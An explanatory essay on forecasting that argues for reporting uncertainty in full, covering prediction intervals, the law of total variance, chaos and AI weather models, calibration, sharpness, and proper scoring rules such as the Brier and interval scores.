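# Why forecasts should report uncertainty in full instead of trying to eliminate it

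## What it means to report a forecast's uncertainty

A forecast is a statement about something nobody can observe yet, such as next month's sales, Saturday's rainfall or the number of hospital beds an epidemic will fill. For most of the history of forecasting, forecasters gave a single number. Over the last few decades they have increasingly given ranges and probabilities, and an explicit measure of uncertainty is now the de facto standard in epidemiology, energy and finance, according to *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026).

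People who commission forecasts do not always welcome a range in place of a single number. Spyros Makridakis, who has organised forecasting competitions since the early 1980s, describes the usual dispute in the closing section of *Forecasting*, the review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020). Executives want to know exactly what their firm will sell next month so that they can set the production schedule. The forecaster gives them a range that sales will fall inside most of the time. They object that forecasting must reduce uncertainty, not increase it, and that such a wide range is useless for practical decisions. Makridakis replies that the range is the best available estimate of how uncertain next month is, and that experience suggests it is too narrow.

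The executives' complaint is partly reasonable, because forecasting should reduce uncertainty, and good forecasting does. But the executives also want the remaining uncertainty eliminated, which no forecaster can do. Makridakis and Taleb (2009) see behind all forecasting, from augurs to economists, the same wish to reduce the uncertainty of the future or, ideally, to eliminate it.

### One sales forecast, taken apart

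*Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of a firm whose forecasting method predicts demand of 500 units for a product. The standard deviation of the method's past errors (the usual measure of their spread) is 20 units. If the errors follow a normal curve and future errors resemble past ones, the firm can draw a bell-shaped curve centred on 500 and read from it the probability that demand will fall in any given range. For instance, the probability that demand will be between 490 and 510 is 38.3%. This curve is the forecast distribution, which *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) defines as the probability distribution of future observations given the information available at the time of forecasting.

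The figure of 500 is the point forecast, a single number that is usually the mean or the median of the forecast distribution. The two are equal on a symmetrical curve. They differ for slow-selling goods, because sales cannot fall below zero but can run far above the average. An executive who asks for exact sales is asking for the point forecast and hoping it comes true. Even if every assumption behind the curve holds, demand will be exactly 500 units only about one time in fifty.

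A quantile is a value that the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. The 2.5% quantile of this forecast is 460.8 units and the 97.5% quantile is 539.2. The outcome has a 95% probability of falling between them, so they form a 95% prediction interval. In the general rule from *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), F(y) is the probability that the outcome is at most y, and the interval with probability 1 − α runs from F⁻¹(α/2) to F⁻¹(1 − α/2), where F⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding quantile. Setting α to 0.05 gives the interval above. Setting it to 0.2 gives an 80% interval, from about 474 to 526 units, which is narrower because it covers less of the probability.

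One month's sales cannot show whether a forecaster's 95% intervals are reliable. Sales of 545 units would fall outside the interval, but about one outcome in twenty should. Over a hundred forecasts, about 95 outcomes should fall inside their intervals. If only 77 do, the forecaster knows less than the intervals imply. The share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals is called coverage.

People often mistake a prediction interval for a confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty in an estimated quantity such as average demand. With plenty of data, a firm can know its average demand almost exactly and still be very unsure of next month's demand. A confidence interval in a sales report can therefore seem to show all the uncertainty while leaving out most of it.

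All these numbers come from the same curve. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats point forecasts, quantiles and prediction intervals as summaries of the forecast distribution. The full distribution cannot be recovered from a point forecast alone. If the standard deviation were 200 units instead of 20, the 95% interval would stretch from 108 to 892, but the point forecast would still be 500. Someone who sees only the 500 cannot tell whether the month's outcome is nearly certain or highly uncertain.

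The executives are right that the production schedule needs one number, but that number is a decision, and the forecast is only an input to it. In another example from *Choice under uncertainty*, a firm with a point forecast of 100,000 units reasonably bases two different decisions on it. The firm sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 from its manufacturer in case demand runs high.

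### Two versions of the thesis

The view that forecasters should report uncertainty in full has a strong version and a weaker one. Makridakis and Bakas (2016) argue for the strong version in *Forecasting and uncertainty*. They surveyed predictions of weather, natural disasters, economies, politics and illness, and found little or no improvement in accuracy over time except in weather forecasting. They concluded that the field's emphasis "must shift from accuracy to the realistic estimation of uncertainty".

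Makridakis and Bakas use oil as an example. In January 2015 the price of a barrel fell below $45, less than half its level a couple of years earlier, and the great majority of forecasters missed it. Makridakis and Bakas think nobody could have predicted the timing or size of the fall. But oil had gone from about $4 to over $10 at the end of 1973, reached $38 in 1981, dropped to $11.50 in 1986 and stood above $100 for most of 2008. Given that record, nobody could rule out another collapse, and oil-producing countries could have protected themselves with long-term fixed-price contracts. On the strong version, a forecaster who got the price wrong but gave a realistic probability of a collapse would have done the more important part of the job.

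*Forecasting in social settings*, which Makridakis also co-wrote, presents the weaker version. It gives forecasting two primary tasks: to provide point forecasts that are as accurate as possible, and to specify or summarise the forecast distribution. It does not rank them, but it calls forecasting without a clear statement of uncertainty "not far removed from fortune-telling". *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) quotes earlier work that takes a position in between, holding that estimating uncertainty is "as important as the forecasts themselves".

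The weaker version is easier to defend, because the strong one depends on the claim that accuracy has stalled. Makridakis and colleagues report that in one large area it has not. They took the best methods from three of Makridakis's competitions, each of which compared methods on a large collection of time series, and ran each method on the data from all three. On the data from the first competition, in 1982, the best method of the time had an average error of 17.0%, while a method from the fourth competition that combines several standard ones had an average error of 15.9%. The gain is modest, but it makes giving up on accuracy seem premature.

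There is also recent evidence that the two tasks are separate. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) ranks 25 methods on sales data from an online marketplace, once by the accuracy of their point forecasts and once by the quality of their prediction intervals. The correlation between the rankings is only 0.39, which is not statistically significant, and some methods move up to sixteen places. The rankings agree much more closely where demand is regular, so a firm with erratic sales that chooses a method on point accuracy alone may well get poor intervals. This is a good reason to judge both tasks, though it does not show that one matters more.

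Both versions are compatible with reducing uncertainty. Makridakis and Bakas want economic forecasters to learn from meteorologists how to become more accurate. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) write in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasts "characterize and reduce but generally do not eliminate uncertainty", which both versions accept. They infer from this that forecasts should be probability distributions.

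In the sales example, suppose the firm learns that a large customer has already signed its order, and that this halves the standard deviation from 20 units to 10. The 95% interval then narrows from 461–539 to about 480–520. Now suppose instead that the firm learns nothing, but the forecaster reports 480–520 anyway because the executives found the wider range unhelpful. The reported interval is the same, but only about two thirds of outcomes will fall inside it, rather than the stated 95%. Under both versions of the thesis, forecasters should narrow the interval in the first case but not in the second.

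### The argument in five premises

The argument for both versions is roughly that some uncertainty remains whatever the forecaster does. The forecaster can measure it, people tend to underestimate it when they aren't told how large it is, and those who know its size can make better decisions. Leaving it out of the forecast therefore does harm, and the forecaster should state it as precisely as the evidence allows. Each step can be challenged on different grounds.

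1. Some uncertainty cannot be removed. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) compares forecasting with rockets and power plants, whose performance has natural limits. Even with perfect input data, it argues, noise limits the precision of a forecast far more than the customer's wishes or the forecaster's skill do. The premise is about most forecasts, not all of them, since astronomers predict eclipses almost perfectly. It would fail if forecasters of sales, prices or epidemics, using only what they could know in advance, regularly brought their errors close to zero.

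2. Forecasters can estimate this uncertainty and check the estimate. Meteorologists do it routinely. Take all the days on which they announced a 30% chance of rain and count the wet ones: if the share is near 30%, the forecasts were well calibrated. Nobody ever observes the true distribution behind a single day's weather, and the check does not require it, because, as Gneiting and colleagues stress, it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. The premise would be false if good calibration in the past told us nothing about calibration in the future. For some quantities that is a live possibility. Makridakis himself grants, in the same closing section that defends prediction intervals, that forecasters can measure uncertainty only where it is not fat-tailed, meaning where extreme outcomes are about as rare as a normal curve makes them.

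3. The estimates in use tend to understate it. When Makridakis and colleagues applied two standard families of models to data from the first and third competitions, intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained as few as 76.8% of outcomes and never more than 95%. What would count against the premise is a broad record of intervals that cover what they promise, and parts of such a record now exist. The combined method from the fourth competition reached 94.5% on the same data. *Choice under uncertainty* notes with some surprise that intervals in the fifth competition had the required coverage. Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five time series foundation models, which are large models trained in advance on many series, and found no systematic over- or underconfidence. This is the premise most likely to go out of date. The argument could survive without it, since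 an interval of the right width is still worth reporting.

4. Good decisions depend on it. A shop that stocks 500 units in the example above has an even chance of running out, while one that stocks 539 runs out about one time in forty. Which is wiser depends on what an unsold unit costs compared with a lost sale, and the shop cannot weigh the two without knowing the spread. Doctors face the same problem. Makridakis and Bakas cite an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which 118 physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder. A doctor who knew how poor the odds were would order more tests or ask for a second opinion. To refute the premise, one would have to show that the best action usually stays the same however wide the distribution is. Sometimes it does: if a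 unit too many costs exactly as much as a unit too few, the shop should stock the median whatever the spread.

5. Users can act on it. Few people want to study a probability curve, and they may not need to. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) suggests that the best summaries are often a few percentiles and the probability of some bad event, and draws on cases as far apart as whaling quotas, the worldwide HIV/AIDS epidemic and the number of graduate students a department should admit with funding. The evidence that would sink this premise is experimental: people who receive the probabilities would have to choose no better, or worse, than people who receive a single number. Makridakis's executives are a warning here. They had the interval in front of them and could not see what to do with it.

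## Which uncertainty can be reduced and which cannot

According to the first premise, some uncertainty remains whatever the forecaster does. Information does reduce uncertainty, as it did when the firm in the earlier example learned that a large customer had signed its order. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, gives how much uncertainty a piece of information removes and how much it leaves.

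### How information reduces uncertainty

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If Y is the quantity to forecast and X is what the forecaster knows, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

E means an average, and the upright bar means "given". The first term on the right is the variance that remains, on average, once the forecaster knows X. The second is the variance of the best point forecast, which changes with X. The total on the left does not depend on what the forecaster knows, so learning X moves variance from the first term to the second.

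Suppose a shop sells an average of 150 units a day, with a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. It sells about 27.1 more units on a weekend day than on a weekday. Two days in seven fall on a weekend, so the day of the week explains a variance of 27.1² × 2/7 × 5/7, or about 150. The shop also runs a promotion on half of all days, regardless of the day of the week, and each promotion adds 20 units. Promotions therefore explain a variance of 20² × 1/2 × 1/2, or 100. A forecaster who knows whether tomorrow is a weekend day and whether there will be a promotion is left with a variance of about 150 and a standard deviation of about 12.2.

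Further study of weekdays and promotions would not reduce the standard deviation of 12.2. More years of the same records would give better estimates of the 27 units and the 20, which the formula treats as known, but reducing the remaining variance of 150 would take new information. When customers decide independently of one another, the number who buy typically follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. This is why a shop with average sales of 150 might have a variance of 150 left over. If a third of its customers began to order a day ahead, only the other 100 or so sales would still be uncertain, and the standard deviation would fall to 10.

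| What the forecaster knows | Variance explained | Variance left | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sales only | 0 | 400 | 20.0 | ±39 units |
| Also the day of the week | 150 | 250 | 15.8 | ±31 units |
| Also promotions | 250 | 150 | 12.2 | ±24 units |
| Also advance orders | 300 | 100 | 10.0 | ±20 units |

The first term is an average, so on a particular day information can widen the forecast distribution. News of a coming storm, for example, might make the shop's forecast of tomorrow's sales less certain. The second term means that a better-informed forecaster's point forecasts vary more from day to day, because they follow the weekday and the promotions. Executives may find this odd, since someone who forecasts 150 every day is more consistent despite knowing less.

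A fact can improve a forecast and still explain little of the outcome. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, use 13,648 days of rainfall records from Amsterdam, where it rains on 50.6% of days. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today raises the share of correct predictions to 69.4%. But the variance of the outcome (counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0) falls only from about 0.25 to 0.21, so today's weather explains roughly 15% of the variance.

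### Chance, chaos and people's reactions

Some uncertainty remains because the process itself involves chance. If someone flips a fair coin ten times, the best forecast is five heads, and Makridakis and Taleb put the probability of getting exactly five at 0.246. Records of earlier flips do not help, because the flips are independent. A physicist who could measure the force and spin of every toss might do better, so what looks like chance may partly be ignorance. Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatory and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. The line between them often depends on what one could measure, but a forecaster who has to answer before the toss gives the same probabilities whichever kind it is.

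Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded chaos theory, showed that a forecast can fail even when chance plays no part. If physical laws completely determined the weather, an exact description of today's atmosphere would yield an exact forecast for tomorrow. But nobody has an exact description, because instruments have errors and weather stations are scarce where few people live. In a chaotic system, the error in the starting point grows exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season.

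Recht (2026), in *Cool’s Moving Out and Moving In*, illustrates this with a rule that contains no randomness. The rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 3.9 × x × (1 − x). Two sequences that start at 0.200 and 0.201 are still close after three steps, at 0.303 and 0.311. After eleven steps they are at 0.34 and 0.72, and the first is useless as a forecast of the second.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurement can extend a weather forecast only up to a limit. If errors always doubled every two days, each halving of the initial error would add two days to the forecast, and cutting it a thousandfold would add about twenty. But errors in the atmosphere's small motions grow fastest and then spread to the large ones, so each halving adds less time than the one before. If the first adds five days, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter and so on, even an endless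 series of improvements never adds more than ten days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this spread of error from small motions to large ones the "real" butterfly effect, and on the standard view it sets the upper limit of weather prediction.

Meteorologists usually put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. The figure is often attributed to Lorenz, but Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later experiments changed the estimate only slightly. One found that reducing today's errors in the initial conditions to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

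Makridakis and Bakas mistakenly take Lorenz's limit as a reason to doubt long-term climate predictions. Chaos limits how well we can forecast the weather on a particular day, but we can still forecast averages over many days. In Paris the average temperature on 1 January from 1900 to 2007 was 3.9°C, and individual years ranged from 13 degrees below that to 8 above. A forecaster in 2007 could not have said how warm 1 January 2013 would be, but could have predicted that January would be colder than July.

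Forecasts about people have a further source of uncertainty, because people may react to the forecast. Suppose that 1,000 cars would use a coastal road on a holiday if nobody published a forecast, and that every 100 cars in a published forecast persuade 50 drivers to stay away. If the traffic agency announces 1,000 cars, only 500 come. If it announces 500, 750 come. If the agency knows the size of the reaction, it can solve f = 1,000 − 0.5f to find the forecast that will come true, which is 667. But it has to estimate the reaction, which may change from one holiday to the next. If every 100 cars in the forecast put off between 30 and 70 drivers, a forecast of 667 could bring between 533 and 800 cars.

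In financial markets, traders' reactions to a forecast can make the forecast wrong. If they believe a prediction that a share will rise from 100 to 110 tomorrow, they buy it today until it costs nearly 110, which leaves little of the rise for tomorrow. A hurricane warning changes how many people are in the storm's path, but it doesn't affect where the storm goes.

### Irreducible in principle, or with today's information

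In the first premise, irreducible uncertainty means the uncertainty that remains after the forecaster has used all the information available at the time. A stronger claim is that some uncertainty would remain no matter what information anyone collected. Lorenz's argument supports the stronger claim for weather, and recent work has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted.

Vonich and Hakim tested it with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to predict weather from decades of past data. They started a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a past date and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly made slight adjustments to the starting state to shrink the error. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Over 732 starting times in 2020, the procedure cut the squared error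 at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 forecasts with starting states adjusted to reduce error over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit.

It is unclear how much of this result reflects the atmosphere rather than GraphCast itself. A starting state in GraphCast consists of millions of adjustable numbers, and the procedure may have changed some of them in ways that offset the model's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

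Such models may also not behave like the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the usual AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. Tiny disturbances grow slowly in them, whereas in physics-based models they grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Of the four versions of Pangu-Weather they tested, the one that advances the weather 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small disturbances grew much faster, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Vonich and Hakim argue in response to such concerns that their forecasts matched real weather, not a simulation, so the atmosphere must be at least that predictable on large scales. That is a fair point, but they selected the starting states using the same weather that the forecasts then matched. The evidence does not establish how far ahead the weather can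 ultimately be predicted.

Some uncertainty will remain when a forecast is issued, even if the ultimate limit of predictability is still unsettled. Vonich and Hakim could find their starting states only because they already had the following weeks' weather data, and they say that nobody yet knows how to identify such states in real time. Similarly, a shop ordering stock tonight might be certain of tomorrow's sales if it knew what its customers were planning, but it has to order without knowing. An honest forecast interval therefore depends on what the forecaster can know before the decision is due.

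A shop deciding whether to spend money on better forecasts needs to know whether the remaining uncertainty can be reduced. If the uncertainty comes from orders that customers have already placed with a wholesaler, the shop can ask for the data. If it comes from thousands of people who have not yet made up their minds, the money is better spent on extra stock.

### The record in business and economics

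Makridakis and Taleb assembled evidence suggesting that forecasters of sales and prices cannot bring their errors close to zero. They report average errors for 4,004 series, mostly economic, financial and business data, from Makridakis's first and third forecasting competitions. Repeating the last observed value gave an average error of 17.9% over forecasts from one to eighteen periods ahead. Adjusting for the season reduced it to 16.0%. Also averaging recent values to smooth out random noise reduced it to 15.0%, and assuming as well that the latest trend would fade reduced it to 13.6%. The statistically more sophisticated Box–Jenkins method did slightly worse, at 14.2%. The best method's average error was therefore about a quarter lower than the crudest one's, and it grew from 8.7% one period ahead to 19.2% eighteen periods ahead.

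These figures are only an upper bound on irreducible uncertainty. The methods extrapolated each series from its own past, so X in the variance formula was very small. A firm that knows its promotions, prices and order book has more information to forecast from. Expert judgement may not supply what the statistical methods lack. Makridakis and Taleb cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which mechanical prediction generally equalled or beat the experts. They also cite many studies in which professional fund managers did no better than a random selection of shares. Some managers have long winning streaks, but chance alone would produce some. Among 8,192 funds with an even chance of beating the market each year, one should do so thirteen years running.

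The average daily change in the Dow Jones index of American shares from 1900 to 1910 would have been an excellent forecast for the following decade, but after that, one decade's average was no longer a reliable guide to the next. An investor with $10,000 in the index at the start of 1930 would have had $10,334 at the end of 1939, while the same sum at the start of 1990 would have grown to $44,307 by the end of 1999. Daily temperature changes in Paris had nearly the same spread in every decade. Makridakis and Taleb attribute the difference to people's ability to influence share prices, and assert that most real-life series behave like the Dow. Their evidence for "most" is thin, because of the four long series they examine, two are weather records and two are share prices. Share prices are also the extreme case, since traders compete to eliminate any pattern they can find, whereas a shop's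 customers have no such motive to make its sales unpredictable.

Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba (2009), in *Forecasting and uncertainty in the economic and business world*, also conclude that accurate forecasting in business and economics is usually impossible, and that those who believe otherwise suffer from an illusion of control. Their companion essay, *Ending the Illusion of Control*, gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, which in April 2008 expected the world economy to grow by 3.7% that year and by about as much in 2009. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and world output shrank in 2009.

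The financial crisis is a striking example but weak evidence, because anyone who looks only at surprises will find forecasts that failed. The competitions are better evidence because their organisers did not choose the series for being hard to predict. They support the premise in its modest sense, which is that errors remained large given the information forecasters had, and neither more elaborate methods nor expert judgement got rid of them. The competitions do not show that better data would also have failed to remove those errors.

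### Weather, where forecasters did reduce uncertainty

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Forecasts Fail. What to Do Instead* compares business surprises to earthquakes and hurricanes, and advises managers to prepare for several contingencies instead of seeking predictability. Hurricanes are an awkward comparison because meteorologists have become much better at predicting them. Weather is the best counterexample to pessimism about forecasting. According to Recht, weather forecasts gained about one day of useful range per decade between 1985 and 2020.

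Meteorologists did this while making their uncertainty more explicit, through ensemble forecasting. A forecasting centre runs a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to show the range of possible outcomes (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026). The forecasters first estimate how likely different states of the atmosphere are, given the imperfect measurements. They draw a few dozen starting states from that distribution and run the model forward from each. If it rains in 40 of 50 runs, the raw chance of rain is 80%. They then use past forecasts and outcomes to correct this figure for the model's biases. The further the runs spread apart, the more Lorenz's problem matters that day and the less predictable the weather is.

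AI models have recently sped up this progress. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 historical storms. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to an AFP report in eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates the gain with roughly a decade of earlier progress. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in live use through 6 September 2026, the model's errors in predicting storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

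Part of this gain came from reducing uncertainty that experts had thought irreducible. One earlier estimate was that forecasting weather from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models do it with about forty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is because the models learn from coarse data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without reproducing the rapid growth of errors that comes with them. If they are right, some of the uncertainty attributed to the atmosphere came from the forecasting methods, and forecasters should expect to revise their estimates of how much uncertainty is irreducible.

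But even if a three-day forecast is now as accurate as a two-day forecast used to be, the error still grows with every further day. According to DeepMind's own charts, the average error in a storm's position is about 100 km three days ahead, which can decide whether a city is hit directly or only gets some wind. A storm's strength also remains hard to predict. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested the method behind DeepMind's model on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms in the comparison of tracks, the method gave more probability to the places where the storm went than the leading European physics-based ensemble did. However, it still tended to forecast winds that were too weak.

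Google DeepMind has used the model's speed to describe the remaining uncertainty in more detail. It produced 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and produces 1,000 for each cyclone in 2026. A scenario with a 1% probability, such as a sudden strengthening just before landfall, would be missing from about 60% of sets of 50, but should appear about ten times in a set of 1,000. DeepMind gives this as a reason for the larger ensemble, since the rare scenarios are often the dangerous ones.

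Weather forecasting therefore supports the first premise but weakens the strong version of the thesis. Even though weather is chaotic, decades of work on accuracy have given people an extra day to board up windows and leave, which helps them more than an accurate statement of the old uncertainty would have. It would be a mistake to stop working on accuracy in other fields because their forecasts are still bad. But an official deciding three days ahead whether to evacuate a town still faces a forecast error of about 100 km, and needs to know how likely the storm is to arrive.

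## How to tell a precise statement of uncertainty from a vague one

Suppose a forecaster tells an official that a storm has a 30% chance of hitting a town. The forecast allows for either outcome, so sceptics infer that nobody can test a probabilistic forecast. They also object that a forecaster who gives a wide enough prediction interval can never be wrong. If they are right, the second premise, that forecasters can estimate uncertainty and check the estimate, is false.

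The complaint about wide ranges is fair when a range comes without a probability. "Sales will be between 0 and 10,000 units" is safe but tells a firm almost nothing. A 95% prediction interval, however, should miss about one outcome in twenty, so it can be too wide as well as too narrow. If a firm's 95% intervals contain all of the next hundred outcomes, they are probably too wide, because accurate intervals with independent misses would do that only about once in 170 attempts.

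### Calibration

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, as in the earlier check on days with a 30% chance of rain. For a quantity such as sales, this means that for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of outcomes falls below the forecast's p-quantile. For example, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, and half fall below the median.

Gneiting and colleagues make this exact by imagining two distributions for each occasion t. The forecaster states F_t, while G_t is the true distribution that produces the outcome. The forecasts are calibrated if, as the number of occasions T grows,

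(1/T) × Σ G_t(F_t⁻¹(p)) → p for every p between 0 and 1.

Here F_t⁻¹(p) is the forecaster's p-quantile, and G_t gives the true probability that the outcome falls below it. These probabilities have to equal p only on average, so they can be above p on some occasions and below it on others.

In practice the forecaster checks where each outcome landed in the stated distribution, without using G_t. In the sales example with a point forecast of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, sales of 520 land at the 84th percentile. Over many months these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about a tenth of them in each band of ten. If they do not, a histogram of the percentiles shows what is wrong. A U shape means that too many outcomes landed in the tails, usually because the distributions were too narrow. A slope means that the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. A hump in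 the middle means that the distributions were too wide, as happens when a forecaster pads every interval to be safe.

### Sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, the long-run frequency. Another gives 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days forecast at 50%, all of those at 100% and none of those at 0%. But only the second forecaster can tell people which days will be wet.

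Calibration is even easier to achieve than this example suggests. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Roughly, the forecaster tracks which stated probabilities have been too high or too low, and chooses the next forecast, partly at random, to offset those errors. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone cannot identify an expert.

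The two rain forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast distribution is. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before the outcome is known. Gneiting and colleagues proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration, a principle many have since adopted. By this standard, the best forecaster is the one with the most concentrated distributions among those whose probabilities match the observed frequencies.

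Gneiting and colleagues tested the principle in a simulation of 10,000 days. Each day's outcome was the sum of two independent random numbers, both drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knew the first number, which represented the current state of the atmosphere, but not the second. A "climatological" forecaster knew neither and gave the same long-run distribution every day. Their 90% intervals contained nearly the same share of outcomes, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

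Width is the usual measure of sharpness, but it can mislead when a forecast has two separate peaks. If a firm's sales depend on whether it wins one large contract, its forecast may put nearly all the probability close to 100 units or close to 500. The 95% interval is very wide, although the forecast gives almost no probability to the values in the middle. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes a measure that ignores how far apart the likely values are. If a forecast rules out all but k of n outcomes and treats those k as equally likely, the measure equals (n − k)/(n − 1). It is 0 when no outcome is ruled out and 1 when only one remains.

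### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A user choosing between forecasters often wants one number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. For events, the usual choice is the Brier score, the average of (p − a)², where p is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but reports p. With probability q it rains and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it stays dry and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

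q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so any report other than q makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 30%. Reporting a noncommittal 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting a 0% chance of rain raises it to 0.30.

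Some scores that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the user scores forecasts by the absolute difference between p and a, instead of its square, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 30% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%, so hiding doubt improves the expected score.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that an improper score can reward forecasts for leaving out their uncertainty. They used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each from a set of five model runs. The runs differed too little from one another: the typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set into a normal curve and tried many multiples of the spread as the curve's width. Under four proper scores, the best multiples were between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two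 improper scores, they were 0.05 and 0.02, which amounts to giving a point forecast. One of those two scores, the probability that the forecast gave to values within one millibar of the outcome, had been used by meteorologists to assess real forecasts.

The Brier score also shows why a forecaster did well or badly, because it is the exact sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. Both are calculated after grouping the days by the stated probability. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain in each group. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. According to *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013), DeGroot and Fienberg argued in the early 1980s that users should compare calibrated forecasters by their refinement.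 The table applies the split to the place where it rains every other day, and adds a third forecaster who can tell rainy days from dry ones but is too cautious.

| Forecast | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cautious forecaster is miscalibrated but still scores far better than the one who always states 50%. In the law of total variance, the refinement score is the variance that remains once the forecast is known, so lowering it takes knowledge of the weather. In another of Foster and Hart's examples, rain very often lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can put the days that follow a first wet day in their own group. If it rains on 90% of those days, the variance in that group is 0.09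 instead of 0.25. But if the weather were like independent tosses of a fair coin, nobody could get the long-run score below 0.25.

Poor calibration is easier to repair. If it rained on only 40% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, anyone can read that forecaster's 70% as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that this works in real time as well as in hindsight. The user replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration score, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that other proper scores also split into calibration and refinement, such as the logarithmic score (the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened).

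### Scoring intervals

For prediction intervals, Winkler proposed a proper score in 1972. Take an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an outcome y. The score is

- u − l if y falls inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above it

The interval score, where lower is better, is the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to the size of the miss when the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α per unit, and α is 0.1 for a 90% interval, so each unit of a miss adds 20 points. Makridakis and colleagues note that forecasters rarely used the score until the fourth Makridakis competition adopted a scaled version of it.

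Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and three forecasters each state a 90% interval for it.

| Stated 90% interval | True coverage | Width | Expected cost of misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 68.3% | 40 | 66.7 | 106.7 |
| 67 to 133 | 90% | 65.8 | 16.7 | 82.5 |
| 40 to 160 | 99.7% | 120 | 0.3 | 120.3 |

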